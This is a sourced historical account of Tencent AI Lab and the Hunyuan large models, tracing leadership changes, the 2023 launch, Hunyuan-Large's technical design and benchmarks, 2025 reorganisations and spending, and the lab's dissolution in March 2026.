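# Tencent AI Lab and the Hunyuan large models

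## AI Lab and the start of Hunyuan, 2016 to September 2023

Tencent AI Lab was the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat and one of the world's largest video game businesses. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of large AI models, which it released to the public as a chatbot in September 2023. The lab opened in 2016 and lasted until March 2026, when Tencent dissolved it and moved some of its staff to the Hunyuan team, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). It is hard to establish how much the lab contributed to Hunyuan in its first years, because Tencent's own posts and papers and press reports based on unnamed sources credit different teams.

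### The laboratory and its heads

Tencent began preparing the lab in 2015 and founded it in April 2016, according to Synced's *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017). Zhao reported in *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab* that Xing Yao, a Tencent vice president, initiated it. The lab belonged to the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG), one of Tencent's large business groups. Shen (2019) listed two other Tencent AI laboratories: WeChat AI, which worked on speech-to-text and chatbots for the messaging app, and Youtu Lab, a computer vision laboratory that dates from 2012.

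AI Lab had four research fields: machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing. In a press statement, Tencent (2017) said the lab had more than 50 scientists and more than 200 engineers to turn the scientists' results into products, and that over a hundred Tencent products already used its technology. Yao told Synced that Facebook ran research and application as two departments, while Tencent had combined them in one. Shen reported that, according to Tencent executives, the lab worked without performance targets. Its early showpiece was Jueyi, a program for the board game Go that won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament.

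Sources differ about who ran the lab and when. Yao founded it, but *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (The Heart of Machines, 2026) names Tong Zhang, a machine learning researcher who had run Baidu's Big Data Lab, as its first head. Zhang became executive director on 23 February 2017, according to *Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves* (Geng, 2019). Some accounts give March because the public announcement, covered in South China Morning Post's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab*, came a month later. In May 2017 Tencent made Dong Yu, a speech recognition specialist from Microsoft, deputy director and head of a new branch in Seattle.

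Tong Zhang left on 31 December 2018. A Tencent spokesperson confirmed this to Shen in the first days of January, which is probably why The Heart of Machines dates the departure to 2019. Zhang returned to academia in Hong Kong and within three months was due to head a new laboratory there (Li, 2019, *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab*).

The successor was Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher who had spent 20 years at Microsoft and joined Tencent in 2018 to lead its robotics laboratory, Robotics X. His takeover of AI Lab is better dated to the turn of 2019, because Geng described it as new on 3 January 2019. TechNode dates his leadership of both labs to 2018, which does not fit with Tong Zhang's last day. Tencent later promoted Zhengyou Zhang to level 17, its top technical rank, and said he was the first person to reach it. He still directed both labs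 in May 2023, according to China Daily's *Zhang Zhengyou* (2023).

### How a large model comes about

Hunyuan is a family of foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text or images, for instance by predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, a team then trains the model a little further on data from the team's own field.

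The two stages need very different amounts of computation. *Angel-PTM* (Nie, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports from the logs of Tencent's largest machine learning platform that only about a tenth of jobs were pre-training, but that each of these needed hundreds or even thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) for several weeks. Tencent's researchers therefore preferred to train one large base model jointly and share it. Sharing makes a model's origin harder to trace, since many teams can use and improve a model that one or two of them trained.

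Developers can also apply reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model produces answers, a scoring method rates them, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that rated highly. AI Lab had experience with reinforcement learning from games, where the reward is winning. Jueyi's team leader told Synced that the program used deep learning and reinforcement learning.

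A mixture of experts, a design relevant to the early Hunyuan models, splits part of a model into many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) but use only a fraction of them at a time.

### Hunyuan before the chatbot

The Hunyuan name was in use at least seventeen months before the public launch. In April 2022, Min, Kong and colleagues published *HunYuan_tvr for Text-Video Retrieval*, which describes a method for finding videos from a written description. The method builds on CLIP, an earlier model that links images and text, and compares a video with a sentence at three levels: single frames with words, short clips with phrases, and the whole video with the whole sentence. On MSR-VTT, a standard collection of 10,000 captioned videos, it put the right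 video first in 55.0% of searches, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. Both methods used a post-processing step, without which the figure for HunYuan_tvr was 49.7%. All eleven researchers gave their affiliation as Tencent Data Platform rather than AI Lab.

Tencent later used the Hunyuan name for language models too. In an undated post, it announced that Hunyuan had ranked first on CLUE, a benchmark of Chinese language understanding, with a score of 80.888. It said that TEG's Data Platform and Machine Learning Platform teams had built the model with help from Tencent Advertising. By then, WeChat Search was using the model, and Tencent's advertising business was using it to match advertisements to people more precisely.

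The largest of the early models was HunYuan-NLP-1T, a mixture of experts with one trillion parameters. KrASIA dates its launch to December 2022. According to a post by Tencent's advertising technology team, experiments pointed to 1,536 experts as the best compromise for a model of that size. The developers ordered the training tasks from simple to complex. They also halved computation by reusing some intermediate results, and reported no loss of performance. Because a trillion parameters are impractical to run in a live product, they used the large model to train compact ones, a procedure called distillation. The compact models were probably the ones that served advertising, games and cloud customers.

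Memory was the main obstacle to training at this scale. Nie and colleagues calculated that a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up roughly 2,750 gigabytes during training, while a leading GPU of the time held 80. Their system, Angel-PTM, splits the model across many GPUs and stores whatever the current step does not need in ordinary computer memory or on solid-state drives. It moves data in small blocks of fixed size to waste less space. In the best cases, it could handle models more than twice as large as existing systems could, and train up to 89% faster. By March 2023, Tencent had been running it for about a year and had used it for the Hunyuan series. The paper lists affiliations with Tencent, Peking University and Carnegie Mellon University, but no department within Tencent.

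All of Tencent's own publications about the making of these models therefore point to the platform and advertising teams. AI Lab may still have helped, particularly since it was in the same business group as the platform teams. But the lab published its own language work from 2022 under a different name.

Its main product was Effidit, a writing assistant that the lab first released in April 2022. The paper *Effidit* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose thirteen authors all gave AI Lab as their affiliation, says the assistant could complete phrases and sentences, correct errors, polish a passage, turn a few keywords into a full sentence, and suggest words as the user typed. Most functions worked in both Chinese and English. A separate mode for academic writing accepted Chinese keywords and returned English sentences, for people who had to publish in a foreign language.

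Part of the report deals with a problem that every chatbot developer met soon afterwards. Language models of the time, when left to pick the likeliest next word over and over, tended to fall into dull repetition. Shi and colleagues used a method called contrastive search to prevent it. At each step the program takes the few likeliest candidates (typically between three and ten) and gives each one a score:

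score = (1 − α) × probability − α × similarity

"Probability" is the model's estimate of how likely the candidate is to come next, and "similarity" is how closely the candidate resembles the most similar word already in the text. The developer sets α. When α is zero, the program picks the most likely word, and higher values penalise repetition more. So by 2022 AI Lab had people who knew how to get usable text out of a language model, while the teams that had trained Tencent's largest model worked elsewhere in TEG.

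### The HunyuanAide project

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies hurried to announce rivals. In early February 2023 a Shanghai newspaper listed Effidit and HunYuan-NLP-1T as Tencent's assets in the field, according to TMTPost's *Tencent Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Project Led by Chief Scientist*. On 27 February the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that Tencent had set up a project called HunyuanAide to bring such assets together and build a conversational assistant based on Hunyuan.

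36Kr cited several unnamed sources and published an organisation chart. Zhengyou Zhang was the project's "owner". Below him were three product managers and at least seven team leaders, and seven executives were sponsors. TMTPost's summary names the following people.

| Person | Post at Tencent | Reported role in HunyuanAide |
|---|---|---|
| Zhengyou Zhang | Chief scientist; head of AI Lab and Robotics X | Owner |
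| Dong Yu | Deputy director, AI Lab | Product manager: reinforcement learning and multi-turn dialogue |
| Di Wang | Assistant general manager, AI Lab | Product manager: large models |
| Tian Liu | Director, strategy department | Product manager: commercial use |
| Ying Shan | Director, ARC Lab (in the content business group) | Team leader |
| Shan Lu | President, TEG | Sponsor |
| Dowson Tong | Chief executive, Cloud and Smart Industries Group | Sponsor |
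| Jie Jiang | Vice president, TEG and Corporate Development Group | Sponsor |
| Xiaochun Cui | Vice president, Interactive Entertainment Group (games) | Sponsor |

If the chart was right, AI Lab led the project, with its director as owner and two of its managers running the technical work, including the large models, which the platform teams had handled until then. But Deng, in *Tencent’s ChatGPT rival gets special task force of executives*, noted that the chart also included people from the data platform, and called the project a cross-departmental effort.

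Tencent confirmed much less than this. It replied, in the Chinese wording that uSMART's *進軍類ChatGPT,成立項目組?* reproduced, that it already had work under way in the relevant directions and that special research was advancing in an orderly manner. It would build on its existing large models, machine learning algorithms and language technology. The reply named no project or people and included no chart. Deng got the same answer, though a person familiar with the matter confirmed to the newspaper that work on HunyuanAide was going on.

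Lv (2023), in *Tencent Sets Up Team to Develop ChatGPT-Like Bot*, cites Tencent as saying that the HunyuanAide team had already researched large language, vision and multimodal models, and that it planned bigger models that could also take in sound, images and video. Lv also credits the team with HunYuan-NLP-1T. That is doubtful because, according to Tencent's own posts, the early Hunyuan work came from the platform and advertising teams, and the model came out in December, two months before anyone reported the HunyuanAide project. Lv does not cite Tencent for the sentence about Zhengyou Zhang's leadership.

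The evidence that the project existed is fairly strong, since a second newsroom had its own source and a product of that name later appeared. The evidence for how the product managers split the work is weaker. Only 36Kr reported the split, and when TMTPost repeated Yu's part of it, it said only that the deputy director "may" take charge of that work.

By the summer, Tencent had invited employees to test HunYuan Aide on a web page or inside WeChat, according to KrASIA, which drew on another exclusive by 36Kr. They could use it to draft emails, presentations and social media posts, write and explain code, plan a trip, or make pictures in a choice of styles. Several business units joined the test, and the few employees whose reactions were reported liked the tool.

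### The public launch

Tencent presented Hunyuan to the public on 7 September 2023, at its annual conference for business customers. Cui reported in *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan* that Dowson Tong told the audience the model had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Customers could connect their own software to it or adapt it to their industry. Individuals had to join a waiting list for the chatbot, which was still called Hunyuan Aide.

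The new model had a much lower stated parameter count than HunYuan-NLP-1T, but the two counts are not directly comparable, because HunYuan-NLP-1T was a mixture of experts, which leaves most of its parameters unused at any moment. Neither Tong's figures nor the launch material shows how the two models were related.

Tencent vice president Jie Jiang said the chatbot outperformed GPT-3.5, matched GPT-4 at spotting trick questions such as "what is the safe way to speed", and beat it on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. Jiang also said that Tencent's method produced 30 to 50% fewer false statements than common open-source models. AFP reported these claims in *Tencent claims new AI chat bot skills comparable to ChatGPT* (2023) but said it could not verify them.

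Tencent did not say which department had built the model. Tencent Cloud's *What Is Tencent’s Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?* describes Hunyuan as entirely Tencent's own work, from the model's training down to the computing infrastructure, and adds that more than 50 Tencent businesses had connected to it. Two technical details hint at who was involved. Hunyuan was trained on Angel, the in-house framework already used for the 2022 models, and Tencent had used reinforcement learning to teach it to recognise trick questions, which falls within the area that 36Kr had assigned to Dong Yu of AI Lab. This at most suggests that AI Lab took part, since other teams at Tencent could use reinforcement learning too.

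Both speakers, Tong and Jiang, had been listed as sponsors on 36Kr's chart. Zhengyou Zhang, listed as owner, does not appear in AFP's report of the event. Jiang replaced him as director of AI Lab nine months later, in June 2024.

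## AI Lab's people and research in Hunyuan, 2023 to 2024

For at least a year after the launch, several parts of Tencent built Hunyuan together. In *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, the journalist 覃 (2026) described early Hunyuan as something like a cross-department project, with AI Lab, the machine learning platform, the big data teams and others jointly supplying algorithms, data and infrastructure. 覃 does not specify which team supplied what. An obvious guess is that the lab supplied algorithms, the big data teams data and the platform team computing, though only the platform team's part has much evidence behind it.

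*Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (Si, 2024) credits the Angel platform with solving the difficulties of training and running trillion-parameter models. Angel-PTM, the memory-saving system of 2023, handled training, and a second framework, Angel HCF, ran the finished models. A single training job could use about 10,000 GPUs. According to Si, Angel trained large models 2.6 times as efficiently as mainstream open-source frameworks and could halve the computing cost of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Si also reports that Angel cut the time Hunyuan needed to generate an image from ten seconds to three or four. The article does not mention AI Lab, and Si is a Tencent vice president who heads a separate body, Tencent Research Institute.

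The other business groups mostly used the models. Nearly 700 of Tencent's internal services had connected to Hunyuan by September 2024, up from more than 50 at the launch. Some also adapted the models. Tencent Meeting, the video conferencing service, was the first product to connect a fine-tuned version, which summarised meetings, including any parts that participants had missed while not paying attention.

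覃 blames this arrangement for some of Hunyuan's later difficulties. In older AI research, a laboratory could finish a method, publish or patent it, and leave engineers to turn the experimental code into a product. Work on a large model is harder to divide this way, because data quality, training software, model design, reinforcement learning and evaluation all affect one another and have to change together. Tencent's expertise was spread across laboratories, platform departments and business groups, and it was unclear how Hunyuan would use the lab's results or how the researchers would learn what Hunyuan needed.

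This is plausible, but 覃 wrote it in August 2026, after Tencent had closed the lab, and gives no example of a delayed model or of two teams doing the same work. Tencent also produced large models under the arrangement. It began training a new trillion-parameter model in November 2023 and released a large open one a year later.

### The change of director in June 2024

Jie Jiang became director of AI Lab in June 2024, according to The Heart of Machines, the only source for that date. It mentioned the appointment in March 2026 as background to the lab's closure, and said that Zhengyou Zhang gave up AI Lab in a wider reorganisation but kept the robotics laboratory. Caixin Global, citing an internal Tencent notice, confirms that Jiang oversaw the lab until March 2026 but does not give a start date.

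Jiang was already closely tied to Hunyuan, having presented its test results at its 2023 launch. From June 2024, if the date is right, Jiang both knew first-hand what the models lacked and could decide what the lab's researchers worked on.

Much of the work the lab was known for had little to do with chatbots. The Heart of Machines lists Juewu, a program that beat professional players of the battle game *Honor of Kings*, along with work on protein structure, drug development and the early detection of cancer in medical images. There is no direct evidence that Jiang moved effort from such projects to language models in 2024, though a director from the Hunyuan side had good reason to do so. The Heart of Machines reports no transfer of staff that June, and the lab kept its name and remained separate for another 21 months.

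### The Hunyuan-Large model

It is easier to check whether AI Lab's research reached the models by reading their technical reports. Evidence would include people with posts in both organisations, authors who signed papers for both, or citations of the lab's work. Similar ideas would not be enough, because developers of large models read the same papers and try the same methods, and two Tencent teams could easily have used the same technique independently.

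*Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest document from the period. It describes a model that Tencent released for anyone to download in November 2024. The model was then the largest open mixture of experts built on the Transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token, and can take in up to 256,000 tokens at a time.

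In each layer, one "shared" expert processes every token, and a router also sends each token to one of sixteen specialised experts. When a popular expert reaches its capacity during training, Hunyuan-Large sends the surplus tokens to a randomly chosen expert that still has room. The usual method is to drop those tokens, which wastes data and can make training unstable. The combination of shared and specialised experts came from the closed trillion-parameter model that Tencent had begun training a year earlier.

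The experts also learn at different speeds. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters, and the best rate depends on the batch size B, the amount of data the model processes before each change. The team used this formula:

best rate = 2 × ε_max / (√(B_noise / B) + √(B / B_noise))

Here B_noise is a constant that marks the trade-off between training quickly and using data economically. The rate reaches its peak, ε_max, when B equals B_noise. A specialised expert sees only about a sixteenth of the tokens, so its own batch is about B/16. For batches well below B_noise, the best rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch, which would give the specialised experts a quarter of the shared expert's rate. The team arrived at 0.31. (The report prints the ratio upside down, but its text says that the specialised experts get the lower rate.)

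To choose the model's size, Sun and colleagues first trained a series of small models, with between 10 million and one billion active parameters. From these they estimated how the best number of active parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, grow with the computing budget C:

N = 0.0059 × C^0.5305

D = 3.2 × C^0.50

For Tencent's compute budget, the estimated optimum was 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens. The team chose 52 billion parameters and about 7 trillion tokens, because results change little near the optimum. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the final model has more than fifty times as many active parameters as the largest test model.

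Long inputs also take up a lot of memory, because a language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Hunyuan-Large has 80 attention heads, the units that relate each token to earlier text, but they share eight sets of keys and values, which cuts the storage to a tenth. Each pair of neighbouring layers also shares the same keys and values, which halves the remaining storage. Together, these changes give the 95% saving that the team reports.

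Nearly 1.5 trillion of the 7 trillion training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had written them. The team produced them in four steps:

1. A model wrote questions and tasks based on web pages, code, books and other sources.
2. The team made these clearer and harder, and added more in fields where data was scarce.
3. Specialised models wrote the answers.
4. A critic model filtered the results, and for questions with a definite answer the team also checked whether repeated attempts agreed.

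After pre-training, the team fine-tuned the model on more than a million examples checked by another Hunyuan model, rule-based filters and human annotators. The last stage was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same request and trains the model to widen the gap in probability between them. The gap can widen even while both answers become less likely, so the team added a second training goal to keep the better answer probable.

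The finished model did well against its rivals of the time, as these scores from the report show. Meta made Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V2.5.

| Test | Hunyuan-Large | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 87.3 | 80.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.4 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
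| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 81.8 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 51.1 | not given |

The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, nearly eight times as many as Hunyuan-Large uses. Hunyuan-Large's weakness was graduate-level science, where even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored higher, at 46.7.

### Traces of AI Lab in the report

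Sun and colleagues thank "many teams at Tencent" without naming any, then list more than a hundred central contributors without their departments. The last two are Di Wang and Jie Jiang, who was by then director of AI Lab. 36Kr's chart of the HunyuanAide project had put a Di Wang from the lab in charge of large models. The name is common, but its place next to Jiang's suggests that this is the same person, in which case that part of the chart looks right.

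Neither Dong Yu, whom the chart put in charge of reinforcement learning and dialogue, nor Zhengyou Zhang is among the contributors. The link between the lab and Hunyuan through named posts is therefore real but weak, and it consists of managers. Jiang had worked on Hunyuan before taking over the lab, so Jiang's inclusion is little evidence of what the lab's researchers contributed.

The names shared with earlier papers point mainly to the platform team. Jinbao Xue, Dian Jiao and Yangyu Tao, who co-wrote the Angel-PTM paper, are on the list of central contributors. None of the thirteen AI Lab researchers who wrote the Effidit paper is on it. Other members of the lab could still have contributed, as could people whose part was too small for the list. But if AI Lab had lent Hunyuan its whole language group, some of those thirteen would probably be on it.

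The citations similarly show that research fed directly into Hunyuan but came from the people building it. The formula for learning rates comes from a 2024 paper by Shuaipeng Li and colleagues. At least four of its authors also worked on the model, including Li and Xingwu Sun, the first name on Hunyuan-Large's list.

The only reference clearly linked to AI Lab is C3, a 2020 test of Chinese reading comprehension that Dong Yu and Dian Yu of the lab wrote with two co-authors. Hunyuan-Large scored 82.3 on it, compared with 77.4 for DeepSeek-V2. Any developer could have used C3 to test a model, so the citation is not evidence that the lab helped build Hunyuan-Large.

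### Two lines of AI Lab research

One might most expect to find the lab's influence in synthetic data. In 2024 AI Lab researchers presented Persona Hub, a large collection of descriptions of imaginary people. A developer adds one of these descriptions to the start of a request so that a language model writes, for example, a mathematics problem as a nurse or a truck driver might pose it. With enough different descriptions, the model produces varied training data instead of repeating the same few problems.

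Hunyuan-Large's developers also wanted variety, and they needed it across well over a trillion tokens. They got it by starting from different documents and varying the instructions for the model that wrote the questions. Their description of the method does not mention personas, and their references do not include Persona Hub. A member of the lab may have given advice that was never published, but the published evidence suggests that the two projects used different methods for the same problem.

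The lab's work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, is harder to trace in Hunyuan. AI Lab papers from December 2024 and January 2025 examined two faults in these models: spending far too many steps on easy questions, and dropping promising ideas too soon to try others. Later Hunyuan models had features that seem to address the first fault. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It lets users choose between a "fast-thinking" mode for routine questions and a "slow-thinking" mode for problems that take several steps.

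The Hunyuan team says the two modes are meant to save time and computation. Its account of the reasoning training shows little sign that it tried to shorten the model's thinking. The team used a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same problem several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. In mathematics, logic and science, a checking model compared each final answer with a reference solution and scored it one or zero. A secure test environment ran the computer code. The training set had 150,000 problems, chosen from those the model solved only some of the time. Partway through, the team raised the length limit from 24,000 tokens to 32,000, which gave the model more room to think.

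The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* explains the origin of only some of its methods, and it traces most of those to earlier Hunyuan models. The system for cleaning the training data came from Hunyuan-TurboS, a 2025 model, and the 128,000-token vocabulary came from Hunyuan-Large. The team kept a single shared expert because its own experiments showed that models with none did worse and that a second added little. Alibaba's Qwen3, which the Hunyuan team cites as one of the leading models, already offered a choice between quick and slow thinking, so Hunyuan-A13B's two modes are weak evidence that it drew on AI Lab's work.

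## Hunyuan gets departments of its own, 2025

In 2025 Tencent replaced the arrangement in which several parts of the company built Hunyuan together. It first moved its consumer assistant out of the business group that developed the models, then reorganised the model teams in April and again in December. AI Lab kept its name and its director, Jie Jiang, throughout the year, but Tencent assigned the main tasks of building Hunyuan to other departments.

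### Yuanbao and DeepSeek

Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant app, came out in May 2024 and ran on Hunyuan. Like AI Lab, it belonged to the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG). Early in 2025 Tencent transferred it to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), according to Yicai's *Tencent to Move QQ Browser, Ima, Other Key Products to Cloud Unit*. Dowson Tong, who had presented Hunyuan at its 2023 launch, headed CSIG. In February Tencent decided to move three more products to CSIG from its content business: QQ Browser, which had more than 430 million monthly users; the typing software Sogou Input Method; and ima.copilot, an AI app that the browser's team had launched the previous October.

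In a letter dated 19 March 2025 in Tencent's 2024 annual report (*二零二四年年報*), chairman Pony Ma wrote that the company had reorganised its AI teams some months earlier so they could focus on fast product innovation and deep research on models. The transfer of Yuanbao fits that description, since it left TEG with the models and gave the app to a group that sold products. Ma's letter does not mention AI Lab.

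Yuanbao soon came to depend on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download and use. On 13 February, according to Liu and Guan's *In-Depth* (2025) for Caixin, Ma personally approved adding R1 and DeepSeek's earlier V3 to the app. By 22 February Yuanbao had overtaken Doubao, the assistant made by Tencent's rival ByteDance, and ranked second to DeepSeek's own app among free iPhone apps in China. It reached first place in early March, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Tencent's management told investors that Yuanbao's daily users had risen more than twentyfold between February and March.

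DeepSeek's model was only part of the reason for the growth. Tencent also advertised heavily on WeChat, the video site Bilibili and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for "deepseek" on Baidu. The growth therefore doesn't show how many people came for the better model and how many came because of the advertising. Lu, in *Riding the DeepSeek wave*, described the campaign as a way to give Hunyuan time to improve.

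There is some evidence that Yuanbao's success took computing power away from Hunyuan. According to a timeline attached to Liu and Guan's article, the Hunyuan team suspended part of its training in February to support the DeepSeek service in Yuanbao. This is plausible because the same kinds of chips can train one model or run another for users. But Caixin generated the timeline with AI, and it garbles the names of both Hunyuan and Yuanbao, so the claim is less reliable than the reporting in the article.

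Tencent kept developing its own models. Ma told investors in March that the company had decided to use both in-house and open models, according to Fortune (2025). Early in the year, Tencent also released two Hunyuan models: TurboS, which answers quickly, and T1, which reasons at length before answering. T1 was the more direct rival to DeepSeek's R1. Yuanbao now offered both Hunyuan and DeepSeek models, so Tencent no longer needed Hunyuan to keep the app running, and Hunyuan's developers had to compete with DeepSeek for Tencent's own users.

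### The two model departments

Tencent announced two new departments on 29 April 2025, one for large language models and one for multimodal models, which work with images, video, sound or 3D objects as well as text. Caixin's *Tencent Restructures AI Unit* (2025) attributes the announcement to the company itself, which makes this one of the better documented steps in Hunyuan's history. Shenzhen Daily's *Tencent restructures AI unit* (2025) adds that Tencent changed the duties of two older departments at the same time:

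| Department | Task after the spring of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Large Language Model Department (new) | Hunyuan's text models |
| Multimodal Model Department (new) | Hunyuan's image, video, speech and 3D models |
| Data Platform Department | Managing and developing the data for large models, from start to finish |
| Machine Learning Platform Department | One shared platform for machine learning and big data, used to train and run models |

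The two platform departments had worked on Hunyuan from the beginning. The reorganisation narrowed their role to supplying data and computing, and made the two new departments responsible for the models.

Giving text models one department solved part of the problem of scattered responsibility that 覃 later described. But data, computing and models were still in separate departments, and language work was now separated from multimodal work, a division Tencent removed in 2026.

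AI Lab had no role in this division of labour as Shenzhen Daily described it. Jiang, who was both the lab's director and a senior figure in Hunyuan, could still assign its researchers to work on the models. Shenzhen Daily does not name the heads of the new departments or report any transfer of staff from the lab.

### Spending and recruitment

Tencent's accounts show a very large increase in investment, but most of it began before DeepSeek's success and the new departments. The figures below come from the 2024 annual report and Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

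| Year | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.9 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 76.8 | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 79.2 | 10.5% |

Spending more than tripled in 2024 and then rose by only 3% in 2025. The last three months of 2024 accounted for 36.6 billion yuan, almost half of that year's total. Some press reports give 39 billion, which is the amount Tencent actually paid out that quarter. Caixin's timeline links the surge to GPU purchases made ahead of American export controls.

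In March 2025 Tencent said it would devote a "low-teens" percentage of that year's revenue to capital spending, but it ended up spending somewhat less. Investment slowed during the year, from about 46.6 billion yuan in the first half to 32.6 billion in the second. It was heaviest in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025, when Tencent invested 83.2 billion yuan, more than in all of 2024 or all of 2025.

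These sums cover the whole company, including data centres, offices, land and software. The computers they paid for also served advertising, games and cloud customers. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026) reports Tencent's narrower figure of 18 billion yuan for the 2025 costs and expenses of its new AI products, including Hunyuan and Yuanbao. The fourth quarter accounted for 7 billion of this, nearly twice the average of the previous three quarters. Tencent expected to more than double the annual amount in 2026.

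Even the narrower figure covers both the model and the app. Neither document gives a budget for AI Lab, so the accounts can show that money moved towards large models but not whether it was taken from the lab's research.

In its 2025 results, Tencent attributed a rise in administrative expenses mainly to research and development, including higher staff costs and depreciation from its AI investments. It also announced 28,000 internships over three years across the whole company. It recruited for senior posts in Hunyuan from rivals and from research laboratories elsewhere.

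Two of the year's recruits, Han Hu and Liefeng Bo, specialized in computer vision. Hu came from Microsoft Research Asia. Wu and Li (2026) report in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* that Bo had worked at Alibaba and joined Hunyuan in July 2025, and they identify him as the former head of the Multimodal Model Department. Computer vision had been one of AI Lab's four original fields, so Tencent chose an outsider to run work for which it had once built its own laboratory.

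Bo's department released an image model, HunyuanImage-3.0, in September and a video model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, in November. Tencent told shareholders that its models had become industry leaders in 3D, in making images from text and in world modelling, which means generating or simulating environments. Wu and Li, however, called Hunyuan's progress in the multimodal market limited. They pointed out that the video model, with 8.3 billion parameters, could not generate matching sound and pictures in one step and had not solved lip-syncing. Tencent did not list video among its strengths, so both judgements can be right.

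Tencent also hired from ByteDance, as The Information reported in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up*. 36Kr wrote on 17 December that the offers included doubled pay. Its claim is about individual offers and does not show what Tencent paid its Hunyuan staff in general.

### The December reorganisation

Tencent reorganised the model teams again in December 2025 and created three departments: AI Infra, AI Data and Data Computing Platform. "Infra" is short for infrastructure, the software and machines that let thousands of chips train one model together and then run it for users. The new departments took on the kinds of work Tencent had given to the data and machine learning platforms in the spring.

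The preparations seem to have started earlier. A timeline accompanying Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026) dates the start of a wider overhaul to the second half of 2025, when Tencent was changing teams and working methods to improve its data, and rebuilding its infrastructure for pre-training and reinforcement learning. This timeline is AI-generated too, but it agrees with Tencent's statement to shareholders that during 2025 it recruited leading AI researchers and built processes for improving its foundation models systematically.

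Tencent made Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist and head of both the Large Language Model Department and AI Infra. Yao was known for ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as looking something up. Press reports said that Yao would answer to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as chief scientist and to TEG's president, Shan Lu, as head of the two departments.

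One person now controlled both the design of the language models and the systems that trained them. This matters because the two constrain each other. A mixture of experts, for example, saves computation only if the training software can send each token to the right chips without long delays, and reinforcement learning requires the model to produce huge numbers of answers during training. Under the spring arrangement, two departments had to agree on a change that affected both the models and the training systems.

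The appointment also shows that AI Lab had become less central to Tencent's AI work. In 2023 the company's chief scientist, Zhengyou Zhang, also directed the lab. By the end of 2025 the chief AI scientist was in charge of Hunyuan's language models and had no reported post in the lab.

Di Wang, whom 36Kr had listed in 2023 as one of AI Lab's managers, remained in the Large Language Model Department after the December changes, as Yao's deputy according to press reports. Wang is the clearest case of someone from the lab holding a lasting position in Hunyuan, though one person's career is little evidence about the lab's other researchers.

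Jiang remained director of AI Lab and kept a role in Hunyuan, since the heads of AI Data and Data Computing Platform reportedly answered to Jiang. Yao now oversaw the language models.

### Dong Yu's departure

On 29 December 2025, news came out that Dong Yu, AI Lab's deputy director, was leaving Tencent. The company did not comment publicly. Yu had held the post for more than eight years, longer than any of the lab's directors had served.

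Yu's role in Hunyuan is less clear than Wang's. Yu was responsible for reinforcement learning and dialogue in the 2023 chart, but the Hunyuan-Large report does not list Yu as a contributor. Yu may have worked on other Hunyuan models, or Yu's duties may have changed after the HunyuanAide project.

The news came less than two weeks after reports of the December reorganisation. The timing alone is not evidence that the reorganisation caused the departure, particularly as a researcher of Yu's seniority would probably have started arranging it earlier.

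## The closure of AI Lab and what followed, 2026

Tencent dissolved AI Lab on 20 March 2026, a few weeks before its tenth anniversary. The lab's speech team had reportedly moved to the Multimodal Model Department earlier, and Tencent announced the change to the rest of the lab in an internal notice that day. According to Caixin Global, Tencent kept only the lab's centre for cooperation with universities and moved "some personnel" to the Hunyuan team under Shunyu Yao, its chief AI scientist since December.

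### Where the staff went

覃 reported that the lab's staff went to the Large Language Model Department, which Yao headed, and to the university centre. That fits the notice. In a later account, *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, an English version of a 36Kr article, Cheng (2026) wrote that the lab's core research and development staff had moved to the department, which makes the transfer sound more complete.

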